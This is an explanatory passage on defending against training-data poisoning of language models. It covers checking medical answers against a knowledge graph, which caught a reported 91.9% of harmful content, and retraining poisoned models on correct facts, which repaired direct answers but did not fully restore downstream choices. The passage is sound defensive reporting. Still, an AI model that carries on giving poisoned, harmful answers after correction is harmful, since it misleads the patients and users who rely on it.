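Developers can also check answers without knowing which documents were false. Alber's team compared the medical relationships asserted in an answer with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships. NYU Langone, the medical centre where team member Eric Oermann works, reports that this caught 91.9% of the harmful content. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, gives a precision that implies about one in five flagged passages was a false alarm. The method depends on a reliable and current database, so it suits established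 medicine better than very recent events.

Retraining on the truth may not fully repair a model either. After Tian and Rizoiu trained their affected models on the correct capitals, the models again answered direct questions correctly, but the choices based on their yes-or-no answers did not fully recover.
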